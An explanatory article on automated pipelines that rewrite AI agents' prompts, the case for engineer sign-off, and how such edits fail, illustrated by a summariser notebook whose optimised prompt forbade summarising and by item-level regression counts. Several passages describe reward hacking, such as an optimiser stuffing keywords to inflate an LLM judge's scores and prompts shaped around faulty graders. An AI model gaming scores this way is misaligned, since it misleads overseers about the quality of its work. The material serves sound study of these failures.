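# Human review of automated improvement suggestions: why pipelines need engineer sign-off and where automated edits fail

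## How automated improvement pipelines work and where an engineer approves changes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using software tools. A support agent, for instance, might look up an order, search the company's help pages and then write to the customer. Agent failures are often hard to notice because nothing crashes and a wrong answer reads as well as a right one. To fix a failure, an engineer has usually read records of past runs, guessed at the cause, reworded the agent's instructions and hoped the new wording did no harm elsewhere.

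In 2025 and 2026, several software companies released products that do much of this work. The software reads the records, groups the failures, suggests a cause and drafts a change to the agent's instructions, tools or code. Such a change is an *automated edit*, whoever approves it. *Sign-off* means that a named person must approve the edit before it goes live. Companies disagree about whether automated edits need sign-off, and their products differ accordingly.

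### Why a changed sentence is a changed behaviour

Most of these pipelines change the setup around the language model, not the model itself. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026), a worked example for developers, calls this setup the *harness*. It includes the instructions, tools, rules for routing requests, output requirements and checks. Much of the harness is plain text. The *prompt* is the written instructions the model receives before or with a task. A *tool description* explains what a tool does, what inputs it takes and when to use it. On every run, the harness gives the model this text along with the user's message. The model generates its answer from all of it at once, so nothing else keeps the agent's behaviour the same if the text changes.

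Microsoft's *Introducing Agent Optimizer in Foundry Agent Service* (2026) describes an electronics company's support agent, whose one-sentence prompt told it to be a helpful customer support agent. Microsoft's *optimiser*, a program that proposes new prompt text and keeps the versions that score best, added the return window, the warranty terms and a limit on electrical and medical advice. The agent's score on a set of test tasks rose from 0.60 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect, without retraining the model or changing the code. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how large such gains usually are, because the figures come from a product announcement and the printed output bears the name of a travel-approval agent although the text is about customer support.

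Rewording a tool description can also change what an agent does, because the agent chooses a tool largely by its description. Microsoft's optimiser can reword a description to clarify when the agent should look up an order and when it should search the help pages. An equally small change to the description of a refund tool could change when the agent pays out refunds.

Langfuse, a company that sells prompt management software, points out that a one-line edit to a prompt can affect every request that uses it, including those the agent already handled well. In ordinary code, compilers and exact tests catch some mistakes automatically. Prompt edits have less of this protection because no compiler rejects a badly chosen sentence, and exact tests are less reliable when a language model's output varies from run to run.

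### One failure, from trace to release

*Your traces already know how to fix your prompt*, Pydantic's page about its monitoring product Logfire, gives the example of an agent that summarises legal documents. Nobody has changed the agent's prompt for three months. About one summary in twenty is subtly wrong, stating a term that the contract does not contain. The wrong summaries are spread across forty thousand runs, none of which produced an error message.

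An automated improvement pipeline works from *traces*, which are step-by-step records of single runs that show each model call, tool use and intermediate output. In *The agent improvement loop starts with a trace*, Crowder (2026) explains that traces are needed because an agent's code shows what the agent may do but not what it did with a particular input.

A trace alone does not show that the summary was wrong, so a person or an automated *grader* has to judge it. Users can press a thumbs-down button, and specialists can read selected traces and write corrections. A grader is a rule or model that gives a score. Crowder recommends using plain code as the grader where there is a clear right answer, such as whether the output has the required format, and a language model, called an *LLM judge*, for qualities like helpfulness or tone. An LLM judge or a lawyer could compare each legal summary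 with the contract.

Logfire's optimiser then diagnoses the problem by reading up to a hundred conversations from the last five days, giving the most weight to failures, and looking for a pattern. The weighting matters because a random hundred would contain about five bad summaries, but it depends on earlier feedback having found the failures. If the cause is a broken tool or an exhausted quota rather than the prompt, Logfire reports that separately and does not add instructions to the prompt to fix it. Other products leave more of the diagnosis to people. In Datadog's Bits Evals, the software groups the failures and engineers decide which groups matter (Hoover and Bevilacqua-Linn, *Improve AI agent quality with Bits Evals*).

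For the summariser, the optimiser proposes one instruction, to cite the clause number for every claim when summarising contracts. It supports the proposal with seven traces and shows the old and new prompts side by side in a diff. Logfire rejects any proposal that doesn't point to specific runs. It also sensibly limits how strong the wording can be, since a single adverb can have a large effect. "Prefer" becomes "always" only when the evidence is both frequent and strong.

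The edit might still break something. A case that worked before a change and fails after it is a *regression*. Engineers look for regressions with an *eval*, a repeatable test that scores the agent's outputs. An eval for the summariser might use fifty contracts, some from the failing runs and some that the agent always summarised correctly. A grader would check that each stated term appears in the cited clause. An *eval gate* is a rule that blocks a change unless it passes a set of evals.

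The reliability of a passing score depends on where the test examples came from. Microsoft's optimiser scores each candidate on the same tasks whose failures guided the rewriting, so a high score may partly reflect a prompt that fits those tasks. Engineers usually check whether the gain is real with a *held-out test*, which uses examples the optimiser never saw. Microsoft also offers a command that writes tasks and scoring criteria from the agent's existing instructions, and its example produces 15 tasks. This helps a team that has no tests, but a requirement missing from the instructions will probably be missing from the tests too. In Logfire, passing a test is optional. Customers can accept a diff based on the traces alone, according to Pydantic's *Prompt optimization from production runs*.

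After a person accepts the edit, Logfire stores it as version 8 of the prompt. Users do not see it yet. Engineers first send a small share of traffic to the new version, which they call a canary release, and then move a label named "production" from version 7 to version 8. According to Pydantic, the running agent picks up the new prompt within seconds, without a redeployment or code change. Moving the label back to version 7 restores the old prompt just as fast.

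Pydantic's example allows five minutes to check that the canary's error rate holds steady. That check would catch a prompt that makes the agent crash, but it would probably miss another fault like the original one, which raised no errors and went unnoticed for months.

### Three approval arrangements

The steps above are much the same from product to product, but approval arrangements differ a good deal. There are three main ones.

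**An engineer approves a diff before merge.** OpenAI's worked example ends with a file that contains the diagnosis, a ranked list of recommended harness changes and the evidence for each. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, implements the changes, and a developer approves the diff before it is merged. This normally happens through a *pull request*, a code change submitted for review before anyone merges it. The automated edit then goes through the project's existing tests and review, as a colleague's work would. Arize's *From Signal to PR* describes a similar commercial product, in which an agent can open the pull request and the engineer reviews and ships it.

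OpenAI treats this as a common starting point and lets the developer decide how much to automate. As a team comes to trust its eval gate, the same file can feed a workflow that opens, merges and deploys pull requests without anyone reading them.

**In Fin, one click both accepts and releases an edit.** Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, drafts updates to the material it answers from. According to its product page, the agent uses the new content immediately after that click. The reviewer sees a summary of the reason for each suggestion, the source conversations, and the proposed deletions and additions in red and green, according to Intercom's help pages. The reviewer can also rewrite the text before accepting it, but a careless click sends the edit straight to customers. In Logfire, accepting a proposal only creates a version, and someone must still move the label to release it.

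Fin's suggestions change reference content, not the prompt. This makes little difference to the customer, because the next answer changes either way. It probably matters more for who approves the change. A support manager may know better than an engineer whether a refund policy is correct, but may be less able to foresee what else the new text will affect.

**In some pipelines, an edit that scores high enough is deployed without anyone approving it.** *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline for an agent that helps draft regulatory documents for drug companies. The pipeline rewrites the agent's prompt and tests it repeatedly until the combined score reaches a target, such as 0.8, or it runs out of attempts, for example after ten. A version that reaches the target replaces the old agent, and engineers are alerted only if the attempts run out.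 People can rate the agent's summaries, but the design has no step where someone approves the new prompt.

Bugbot, Cursor's tool for reviewing pull requests for bugs, does something similar on a large scale. Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* describes how it turns developers' reactions, their replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules, which are extra instructions for later reviews. Bugbot keeps testing the candidates against new pull requests, promotes a rule as favourable evidence accumulates, and can disable one that draws steady complaints. Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* confirms that the promotion is automatic. Users can edit or delete a rule, but it may already have affected some reviews by then. Zhao reports that more than 110,000 code repositories had turned the feature on and that it had generated over 44,000 rules.

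In a request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user asks for a mode in which no learned rule becomes active until a person has validated it. The user explains that their team keeps its own rules under version control and reviews every change to them. Bugbot's learned rules are outside that system and may contradict the team's rules.

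### How common automated edits are

The best available figures on how teams write prompts for agents come from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people building agents and interviewed 20 teams. Among 53 deployed agents, people wrote the main prompt entirely by hand in 34% of cases and drafted it by hand with help from a language model in another 45%. Only 9%, about five agents, used an optimiser. One of the 20 interviewed teams had explored automated optimisation. The teams said they preferred methods that they could control and interpret and that let them iterate quickly. Pan and colleagues speculate that optimisers may also add engineering work.

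Pan and colleagues warn against reading their survey results as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey ran from late July to late October 2025, before Microsoft announced its optimiser, and drew heavily on the researchers' own networks and events. The share using optimisers has quite possibly grown since, though vendors' customer counts don't measure by how much. Respondents also reported who writes prompts, which is not quite the same as who approves them. More recent data on code are less reassuring. Amplifying found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 pull requests by coding agents that larger public repositories merged in July and August 2026.

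### The dispute over sign-off

The argument for sign-off is that a person may notice errors that an automated score doesn't reflect. Crowder gives the example of a legal research agent that cites plausible but inaccurate precedents, which might fool an LLM judge but would not fool a lawyer. If the judge makes this mistake, an optimiser trying to raise its score can write the error into the prompt. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in its guidance that noisy feedback can make agents worse and that a bad automatic update reaches every copy of the agent in use. It recommends testing updates before deployment and rolling them out gradually. Separately, it advises teams to enforce approval steps in software rather than rely on convention.

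The argument against sign-off is that it is slow and may add little. Pydantic requires a person to accept each diff but calls it absurd for a one-sentence change to wait for a full deployment. In *Agent Optimization*, written for the software company LaunchDarkly, Yap (2026) argues that people have to define what "better" means but are needed for little of the remaining work. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, goes further. Lin (2026), in *DuetBench*, reports that teams testing the company's self-improving agent accepted 93% of the updates it proposed. Jiang (2026), in *Autopilot in production*, quotes a customer who accepts almost all of them. Jiang expects human oversight to move from individual changes to the choice of objectives and thresholds. All of these companies have a product to sell. A 93% acceptance rate could also result from automation bias, the tendency to follow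 a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Telling good proposals from inattentive review would require knowing how many accepted updates did harm and how many rejected ones would have.

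## A summarising agent whose prompt was rewritten to satisfy four graders

OpenAI and the consulting firm Bain released *Self-Evolving Agents* in November 2025 as a notebook, a document that mixes explanation with runnable code. Its pipeline deploys new prompts without anyone's approval. The notebook includes the rewritten prompts, the graders and part of the logs, so anyone can read the edits as an engineer would before approving them.

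The agent summarises sections of a sample file on the manufacture of a pyruvate injection. The file has about 70 usable sections. The starting prompt is an instruction to act as a summarisation assistant and summarise the text provided. Three methods then rewrite that prompt.

This is a teaching example with a very small search budget. The main loop works through five sections, and the most elaborate method can score at most ten summaries. The faults described below therefore show what review can catch, but they don't measure how often optimisers fail. Kwatra and colleagues write that people running a real system would want someone to approve new prompts.

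### What the four graders reward

Each grader gives a summary a score between 0 and 1.

| Grader | What earns a high score | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical names | Names from a fixed list that occur in the section also occur, spelled identically, in the summary | 0.80 |
| Length | The summary is within 20% of 100 words; the score falls steadily outside that band | 0.85 |
| Similarity | The summary and the section are close on cosine similarity, a numerical measure of how alike two texts are | 0.85 |
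| LLM judge | GPT-4.1 finds that the summary preserves the important technical facts | 0.85 |

The loop accepts a summary if three of the four graders pass it or if its average score is at least 0.85.

Under this rule, the loop can accept an unshortened copy of the source as a summary, because only the length grader rewards brevity. If the agent copies out a 500-word section, the copy contains every chemical name and is identical to the source, so it scores 1.0 on names and on similarity. The LLM judge should also pass it, since no facts are missing. The length grader gives it zero, but three passes are enough for the loop to accept it.

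The chemical-name grader has a less visible problem. Kwatra and colleagues test their graders on a section about the drug substance, [1-13C]pyruvic acid. The sample summary names this substance four times, yet it scores only 0.5 for chemical names. The grader's list spells the name with a capital P and the section does not, so the grader never checks the summary for it. The only list entries it finds in the section are "Water", from the words "Water solubility", and "P", the symbol for phosphorus, which matches any capital P. The summary contains a capital P in "Pyruvate" but has "water" in lower case, so one of the two entries matches and the score is 0.5.

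The agent had done nothing wrong, and the fault was in the grader. The notebook still presents this score as an opportunity to improve the agent, and an optimiser that acted on it would rewrite the prompt to compensate for that fault.

### Three ways to rewrite the prompt

The simplest method uses the "Optimize" button on OpenAI's platform. People upload examples, generate summaries, rate each one as good or bad and write comments, such as a request for bullet points. When they click the button, the platform drafts a new prompt from their feedback and opens it beside the old one. They can repeat the process, and the notebook suggests stopping once more than 80% of the outputs get positive feedback. *Prompt optimizer*, OpenAI's guide to the tool, tells users to always review an optimised prompt by hand before using it in production, because it may do worse than the original on some inputs.

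The resulting prompt is the least troubling of the three. It specifies short bullets in plain language, exact technical terms and no invented information. Several of its lines resemble the sample comments in the notebook, including the ones about bullet points and a separate summary of each subsection. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that those lines came from people's feedback.

The notebook's main loop replaces those people with the four graders and a fixed rewriting prompt. The agent summarises a section and the graders score the summary. If the summary fails, the rewriting prompt gives a language model the agent's current prompt, the section, the summary and some feedback, and instructs it to write a better prompt. The loop makes up to three attempts per section and starts the next section with the latest prompt.

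The feedback in this loop lacks detail. When chemical names are missing, it indicates that some are missing but not which ones. When the length is wrong, it indicates that the summary deviates too much from the expected length, but not that the expected length is 100 words or whether the summary was too long or too short.

The third method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, a general-purpose optimiser that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe in detail. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only the starting prompt, and repeats four steps until it has used up its budget:

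1. **Sampling runs.** GEPA takes a prompt from the pool and runs the agent on a few training examples, three at a time in the paper's experiments. It keeps the traces. An evaluation function returns a score for each run and, where possible, written feedback such as an error message.
2. **Written reflection.** A language model reads the prompt, the traces and the feedback, and works out in words which instructions explain the successes and failures.
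3. **Mutation.** The model writes a revised prompt, and GEPA tries it on the same few examples. If the score doesn't improve, GEPA discards the revision. If it does, GEPA scores the new prompt on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.
4. **Pareto selection.** GEPA chooses which prompt to revise next. For every validation example it notes which prompts hold the top score. It drops any prompt that another prompt beats overall without doing worse anywhere, then picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more examples.

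At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

Pareto selection is meant to preserve useful ideas from prompts that don't have the best average score. Suppose prompt A gives the best summaries of seven sections out of ten, and prompt B does best on the other three, which are full of tables. An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the best average would keep revising A and might never use what B does well. With Pareto selection, GEPA would revise B about three times in ten. On four benchmarks with a small open model, Agrawal and colleagues found that Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always choosing the best prompt so far.

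A bad prompt from the notebook is not good evidence against the GEPA algorithm, whose published results are strong. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 on test questions not used in the optimisation. With a smaller model, it beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by about six points on average while using far fewer runs.

### The summariser told not to summarise

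The main loop finished with version 5 of the prompt. Its list of prohibited actions begins "Do NOT paraphrase, summarize, interpret". The prompt requires the agent to keep the source's order, headings and lists, and to produce output "identical in informational content and structure to the input". A second example from the same method, in the notebook's appendix, also bans paraphrasing and lets the agent remove only repetition.

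An engineer would not need any statistics to reject these prompts. The agent's job is to shorten documents, and the new instructions forbid it.

The standing instruction, which a person wrote, explains the result more directly than the graders do. It calls for prompts that preserve all explicit information "without paraphrasing or omission". The graders probably reinforced this wording, since three of them reward staying close to the source, but the notebook has no experiment that separates the two influences. In another printed run, which also compared models, the same standing instruction and graders led to a sensible prompt for a brief summary without unnecessary details. That run had started from a prompt that already specified a concise summary.

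A reviewer should also have questioned the scores in the log. On the first section, the original prompt failed with an average of 0.805, while version 2 passed with a lower average of 0.762 because it satisfied three of the four graders. Version 5 averaged 0.802 over the three summaries it was scored on. The loop never tried the original prompt on the later sections, so the log contains no evidence that the rewriting improved anything.

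On the last section, version 5 scored 3.000 out of 4 and passed. A complete copy of a long section would get the same score, with perfect scores from three graders and zero for length. The log doesn't include the separate scores, so other combinations are possible, but a reviewer should ask to see that summary.

The notebook's explanation also does not match its code. According to the explanation, the loop ends by restoring the prompt with the highest cumulative score, but the code restores whichever prompt passed most recently. Both rules selected version 5 in this run, so the mismatch did no harm.

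### Sixty words for a grader that expects a hundred

GEPA's prompt looks much better at first. It specifies a single paragraph of one to three sentences that preserves exact names and critical numbers. But it sets a length of 45 to 70 words, with a target of about 60, while the length grader's target is 100.

The grader first works out how far the summary is from 100 words, as a fraction of 100. It ignores a deviation of up to 0.2 and subtracts any excess from 1. For a 60-word summary:

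deviation = |60 − 100| / 100 = 0.4

score = 1 − (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.80

The threshold is 0.85, so a summary that meets the prompt's target fails the length grader. Only summaries of about 65 to 135 words pass, which excludes most of the range the prompt allows.

A 60-word summary loses only 0.2 on one grader, or 0.05 on the average, and can still be accepted if the other three graders pass it. The model that wrote the prompt probably guessed at 60, since the feedback never mentions 100 words. Sixty words might even suit readers better. The notebook gives no reason for choosing 100, so someone who knows the readers would have to decide whether to change the prompt or the grader.

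A few other lines in the prompt are questionable. One tells the agent to treat "[1-13C]pyruvic acid" and "[1-13C]Pyruvic acid" as separate names and to include both when both occur. They are the same substance, so a reader gains nothing from seeing it twice. The most likely source of the instruction is a grader that matches exact spelling and therefore treats the names as different, but this too cannot be confirmed from the published log.

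The prompt also contains a lot of material from the training documents, including batch codes, a 38 mL syringe and a pharmacy department at the University of California, San Francisco. GEPA's standard reflection prompt encourages this by instructing the model to record niche facts that the agent may not have later. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes such content as normal in early rounds and says later rounds should turn it into general rules.

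The notebook's search barely gets beyond the early rounds. Seven of the roughly 70 sections are used for validation, so scoring the starting prompt once uses seven of the ten permitted calls. Agrawal and colleagues used between 1,839 and 7,051 runs per benchmark. *GEPA in depth*, part of the documentation for DSPy, a programming library that includes the optimiser, gives a figure of about 1,330 calls for even the lightest preset on a 100-example task. The details may be useful if the agent will only summarise this one file, but for other drugs they are clutter and could lead the agent to look for facts that don't apply.

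### What the validation score was worth

The notebook describes GEPA's candidates as trained on one dataset and validated on another, but the code loads every section into the training set and reuses the first tenth for validation. As with Microsoft's optimiser, a high score may therefore partly reflect a prompt that fits those examples. The mistake is easy to make, and DSPy's version of GEPA also validates on the training set if the developer supplies no other examples.

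The printed score rose from 0.218 to 0.235. Kwatra and colleagues conclude that GEPA produced a more robust prompt with clearer empirical evidence behind it. A gain of 0.017 on three validation sections is very weak support for that, and the overlap with the training data weakens it further.

The scores are also suspiciously low. A 60-word summary earns 0.80 for length, which alone contributes 0.20 to the average of four graders. An average of 0.235 would leave only 0.14 for the other three graders combined. In the main loop's log, by contrast, no average is below 0.61. Most of the graders may have been returning zero because of a technical fault. If the similarity grader gave 0.94, close to the 0.91 that the notebook's sample summary scored for similarity, and the others gave zero, the average would be exactly 0.235. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it would be reason enough to withhold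 approval until someone had looked at the individual scores.

Other printed results don't match the published code either. The sample summary has 80 words, which should earn full marks for length, but the notebook prints 0.8. It also marks that 0.8 as a pass, although the threshold is 0.85. The GEPA log shows a budget of 20 calls, but the code allows 10. Kwatra and colleagues probably changed the code between running and publishing it. That is harmless in a tutorial, but an engineer cannot approve an edit based on results from a different version of the test.

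### Whether a timed-out evaluation counted as a pass

One log contains the message "Exceeded retries, aborting", followed by "Passed with prompt v2". The loop seems to have accepted a summary that had not been fully graded.

The published code is more careful than that, at least in its main loop. It checks ten times, five seconds apart, whether an evaluation has finished. After the tenth check, it stops waiting and collects whatever results are available. If there are none, the average is zero and the summary fails, so the pass in the log must have another explanation. The results may have arrived just after the last check. Or only some may have arrived, which could be enough to pass because the three-in-four rule divides by the number of results received, not by four. The log may also come from an earlier version of the code.

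A separate function, which compares the new prompt across models, does have the fault. It records a pass if all the results are passes, and in Python that test is true for an empty list. If both models' evaluations come back empty, the function gives the prompt an average score of zero, marks it as passed and adopts it for the sections that follow.

Empty results also distort the feedback, because the function that writes it finds no failed graders and reports that all graders passed. In the main loop, the model rewriting the prompt would then receive that message as the reason for the rewrite.

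An engineer could not have found any of this from a diff of the old and new prompts alone. They would have had to read the code that produced the scores, and few approval screens are designed to encourage that.

### Optimising for a score at the expense of its purpose

These faults follow a familiar pattern. A score stands in for something harder to measure, such as whether a summary helps a regulator. It may be a fair guide as long as nobody is trying to raise it directly, but once an optimiser selects for it, any gap between the score and its purpose becomes a way to gain points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training by reward, presents this as a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality levels off or falls.

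Researchers call the more blatant cases reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports one in which the optimiser broke no rules. An LLM judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords when it compared an agent's explanations with reference explanations. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a block of those keywords, which raised the scores but added no meaning.

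An edit to a prompt is easier to review than retraining, which changes millions of numbers that nobody can read. In this case, the keyword block and the ban on summarising are both visible in the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) examines this advantage using GEPA. It defines reward hacking as any behaviour that raises the score being optimised while lowering the true one, and checks how often the prompt or the model's written reasoning states the trick openly.

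Reviewers can't always tell how a prompt will perform by reading it, though. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find additions to a prompt that would make a model worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. It produced trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, placed around an ordinary formatting instruction. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its answers with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number. A reviewer would probably delete the trivia as irrelevant, but would be much less likely to predict the drop in accuracy, which only running the prompt would reveal.

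### Whether better graders would have been enough

A supporter of automatic deployment can fairly reply that the notebook's faults lie in its tests, not in the lack of an approver. Most of these faults have simple fixes. The name grader could match whole names regardless of case. The feedback could list the missing chemicals and state the 100-word target, as GEPA's developers advise giving the optimiser as much detail as possible. The loop could require a pass on length, so that a copied section would fail.

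The data also needs a better split. GEPA recommends dividing fewer than 200 examples equally between training and validation, which would give the notebook about 35 sections for each. DSPy suggests putting 80% into validation for prompt optimisers in general, and adding a held-out test set. Either split would give validation many more sections than the notebook's seven and keep them out of training.

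This reply is right about most of the specific faults. With those changes and a realistic budget, GEPA might well have produced a good summariser without anyone reading the intermediate prompts. The paper's results on unseen questions make that plausible.

The scores in the notebook did not show that the name grader was counting capital Ps as phosphorus. To find this, someone would have had to wonder why a good summary got 0.5 and then read the code. Some tasks allow an exact check. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tests its optimiser in a simulated environment that can verify whether the agent completed the task, and notes that a harness optimiser is only as trustworthy as the signal it works from. No equivalent check exists for whether a summary is good, so people have to decide how long it should be and which omissions matter.

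Improvements to an LLM judge are also hard to verify. Wahi reports tuning a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt agreed only 51.9% of the time. A team that had checked only the small sample would have trusted the judge far too much. Graders therefore need their own held-out tests with human labels. If an engineer has time to review either the graders or each new prompt, it is probably better to start with the graders, because a faulty grader affects every later edit.

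## What a prompt edit fixes and what it breaks, counted item by item

Even with a reliable grader, a team that looks only at the average score can miss the cases an edit breaks. The average rises whenever an edit fixes more cases than it breaks, however many it breaks. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted fixes and breakages separately for automated prompt edits.

They run the same test items with the old prompt and the new one. Besides regressions, they count *recovered* items, which were wrong before the edit and right after it. With R for the number of recovered items and G for the number of regressed ones, they define two quantities:

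net change: N = R − G

churn: C = R + G

Net change determines how far the average moves. Churn is the number of items whose outcome changed in either direction.

Suppose an agent handles 35 of 50 test cases correctly, and two different edits each bring it to 38, raising accuracy from 70% to 76%. The first edit fixes 4 cases and breaks 1, so the net gain (N) is 3 and the number of changed cases (C) is 5. The second fixes 12 and breaks 9, so N is again 3 but C is 21. Those 9 broken cases are about a quarter of the ones that used to work, and a team might reasonably reject the second edit if customers already rely on them.

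### How much the averages hid

Mitra and Mahmud used GPT-5 as the optimiser and two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, to do the tasks. They used five benchmarks. In Hearsay, the model judges whether a courtroom statement counts as hearsay under US law. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, here in six subjects. IFBench tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its output, and AIME is competition mathematics. In PUPA, the model has to remove private details from a user's request before it goes to an outside model. Each run had at most three rounds of rewriting, and the main study used a single random seed.

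The optimiser learned from one set of examples. Most runs used a second set, for validation, to choose which prompt to keep. From the second round on, the optimiser also saw which validation items its last edit had fixed or broken. The test results below come from a third set, which the optimiser never saw.

| Task | Model | Test items | Accuracy before and after | R | G | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
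| AIME | GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | 53.3% → 50.0% | 3 | 4 | −1 | 7 |
| PUPA | GPT-4o-mini | 38 | 55.3% → 65.8% | 7 | 3 | +4 | 10 |
| PUPA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 44.7% → 71.1% | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| IFBench | GPT-4o-mini | 42 | 40.5% → 45.2% | 6 | 4 | +2 | 10 |
| IFBench | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 42.9% → 66.7% | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 71.4% → 69.4% | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 71.4% → 73.5% | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
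| MMLU | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 75.1% → 77.2% | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |
| MMLU | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 81.0% → 83.3% | 17 | 8 | +9 | 25 |

On the hearsay task, the total changed by only one item with each model, but 17 individual outcomes changed with one model (35% of the test set) and 13 with the other (27%). In five of the nine rows, the number of changed outcomes was at least five times the net change. On PUPA with GPT-4.1 Mini, by contrast, the edit fixed ten items and broke none. Across all nine rows, the edits fixed 101 items and broke 59, or roughly three broken for every five fixed.

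The balance of fixes to breakages depends partly on the optimiser. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) compared several optimisers that wrote prompts for GPT-5 to generate database queries. During optimisation, the edits accepted by one optimiser, ACE, fixed about 1.2 items for each one they broke. The ratio was about 1.5 for GEPA and 3.0 for the team's own method.

One of the hearsay edits shows why a reviewer could not have estimated these numbers from the diff. The original prompt told GPT-4.1 Mini in one sentence to decide whether the given statement is hearsay. The edit replaced that sentence with a six-step procedure, which covers whether the evidence is a statement, whether the speaker made it out of court and what it is meant to prove. It also has a safeguard for statements that are useful only if something inside them is true. The procedure reads sensibly, and validation accuracy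 rose from 76% to 96%. But on the held-out test, correct answers rose from 35 to 36, because the edit fixed seven answers and broke six.

Giving the optimiser a list of what it had fixed and broken had a limited effect. Mitra and Mahmud tested this on the hearsay task using GPT-4o-mini, running the optimiser five times with the list and five times without it. An average of 3.1 of the 25 training examples changed outcome per round with the list, compared with 5.2 without it. Test accuracy fell by more than five points in both cases.

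### Outcomes that change without an edit

Some churn comes from run-to-run variation in a model's output, which occurs even when the prompt stays the same. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 IFBench items, one outcome changed, compared with ten after the edit in their main run with the same model. On AIME, GPT-4o-mini solved four of the 30 problems in one run and three in the next with an identical prompt. This variation probably doesn't explain most of the IFBench churn, but it could easily explain the one-item loss on AIME. A couple of reruns is weak evidence for either conclusion.

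The test sets are also small. If an edit changed outcomes only at random, each changed item would be as likely to recover as to regress. A split at least as lopsided as PUPA's 10 to 0 would then occur about twice in a thousand tries, and one at least as lopsided as IFBench's 12 to 2 about once in eighty. The splits in the other seven rows are all consistent with chance at the usual 5% threshold. Some of those edits may well have helped, but the tests are too small to tell.

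Both task models are well behind the ones companies deploy in late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents, but the general pattern seems to persist in newer models. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) changed the model while holding the prompt fixed, running 900 items 50 times each on every model. They counted an item as changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised accuracy on IFBench by 1.9 points, but while 11.3% of the items reliably improved, 8.3% reliably got worse.

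Xu and Wu also cite an earlier study of small open models, in which a single run missed 42% of the items that had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that had not. A reviewer with a list of regressions from one run can therefore expect some false alarms and some missing regressions.

### Whether gains hold up on new examples

Counting each MMLU subject separately, Mitra and Mahmud had 19 runs, 17 of which returned an edited prompt. Those 17 gained an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on the held-out tests, so about 66% of the gain carried over. Their results section gives this figure, but their introduction and conclusion give 61%, which does not fit their tables. They also give two different counts, three and four, for runs that gained on validation but lost on the test. Their table of individual runs contains three, each of which lost a single test item. A fourth run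 lost on the test after its validation score stayed flat, which may explain the discrepancy.

These averages depend heavily on two runs. PUPA and IFBench with GPT-4.1 Mini gained 26.3 and 23.8 points on the test set, more than half the total for all 17 runs. The other 15 gained an average of 6.4 points on the validation set and 2.5 on the test set.

Under the selection rule that most runs used, the tool also excluded the original prompt from consideration once it had accepted an edit. One run returned a prompt that got one fewer validation item right than the original but two more test items right, which suggests that 25 validation items are too few to choose between prompts reliably. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, argue that every optimised prompt should have to beat the unedited one before a team deploys it.

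Held-out examples are useful only if the optimiser has no access to them. In a separate hearsay trial with an earlier version of the tool, accuracy on 64 test items rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when the optimiser had no access to those items, and to 95.3% when it did.

Larger tests give better evidence that gains can be real. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied GEPA to a GPT-5.4 agent that writes reports with citations. On 500 tasks about topics the optimiser had never seen, the mean score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two more runs with different seeds gained more. Of the 500 tasks, 287 scored higher, 147 scored lower and 66 did not change. The validation gain was 0.202, about two and a half times the held-out gain.

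Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key that listed training questions with their answers and sources. Lumer and colleagues found that the key did not improve performance, even on the questions it covered. They attribute the inflated validation score mainly to choosing among prompts on only 24 examples with a noisy LLM judge. When they removed the key and kept the general rules, the prompt retained about 57% of the gain on a sample of 100 tasks, and the difference from the full prompt was too small to distinguish from chance. A reviewer who deleted the key would have made the prompt much shorter without a loss in performance that this test could detect.

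Other favourable results come from tasks with exact checks. Lu and colleagues report held-out gains of 4 to 11.5 points on four programming benchmarks, each with 482 to 1,530 test items. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) found no noticeable drop when prompts optimised on 150 clinical notes were applied to new samples of up to 5,000. It measured how far different prompts agreed with each other, which is weaker evidence than accuracy.

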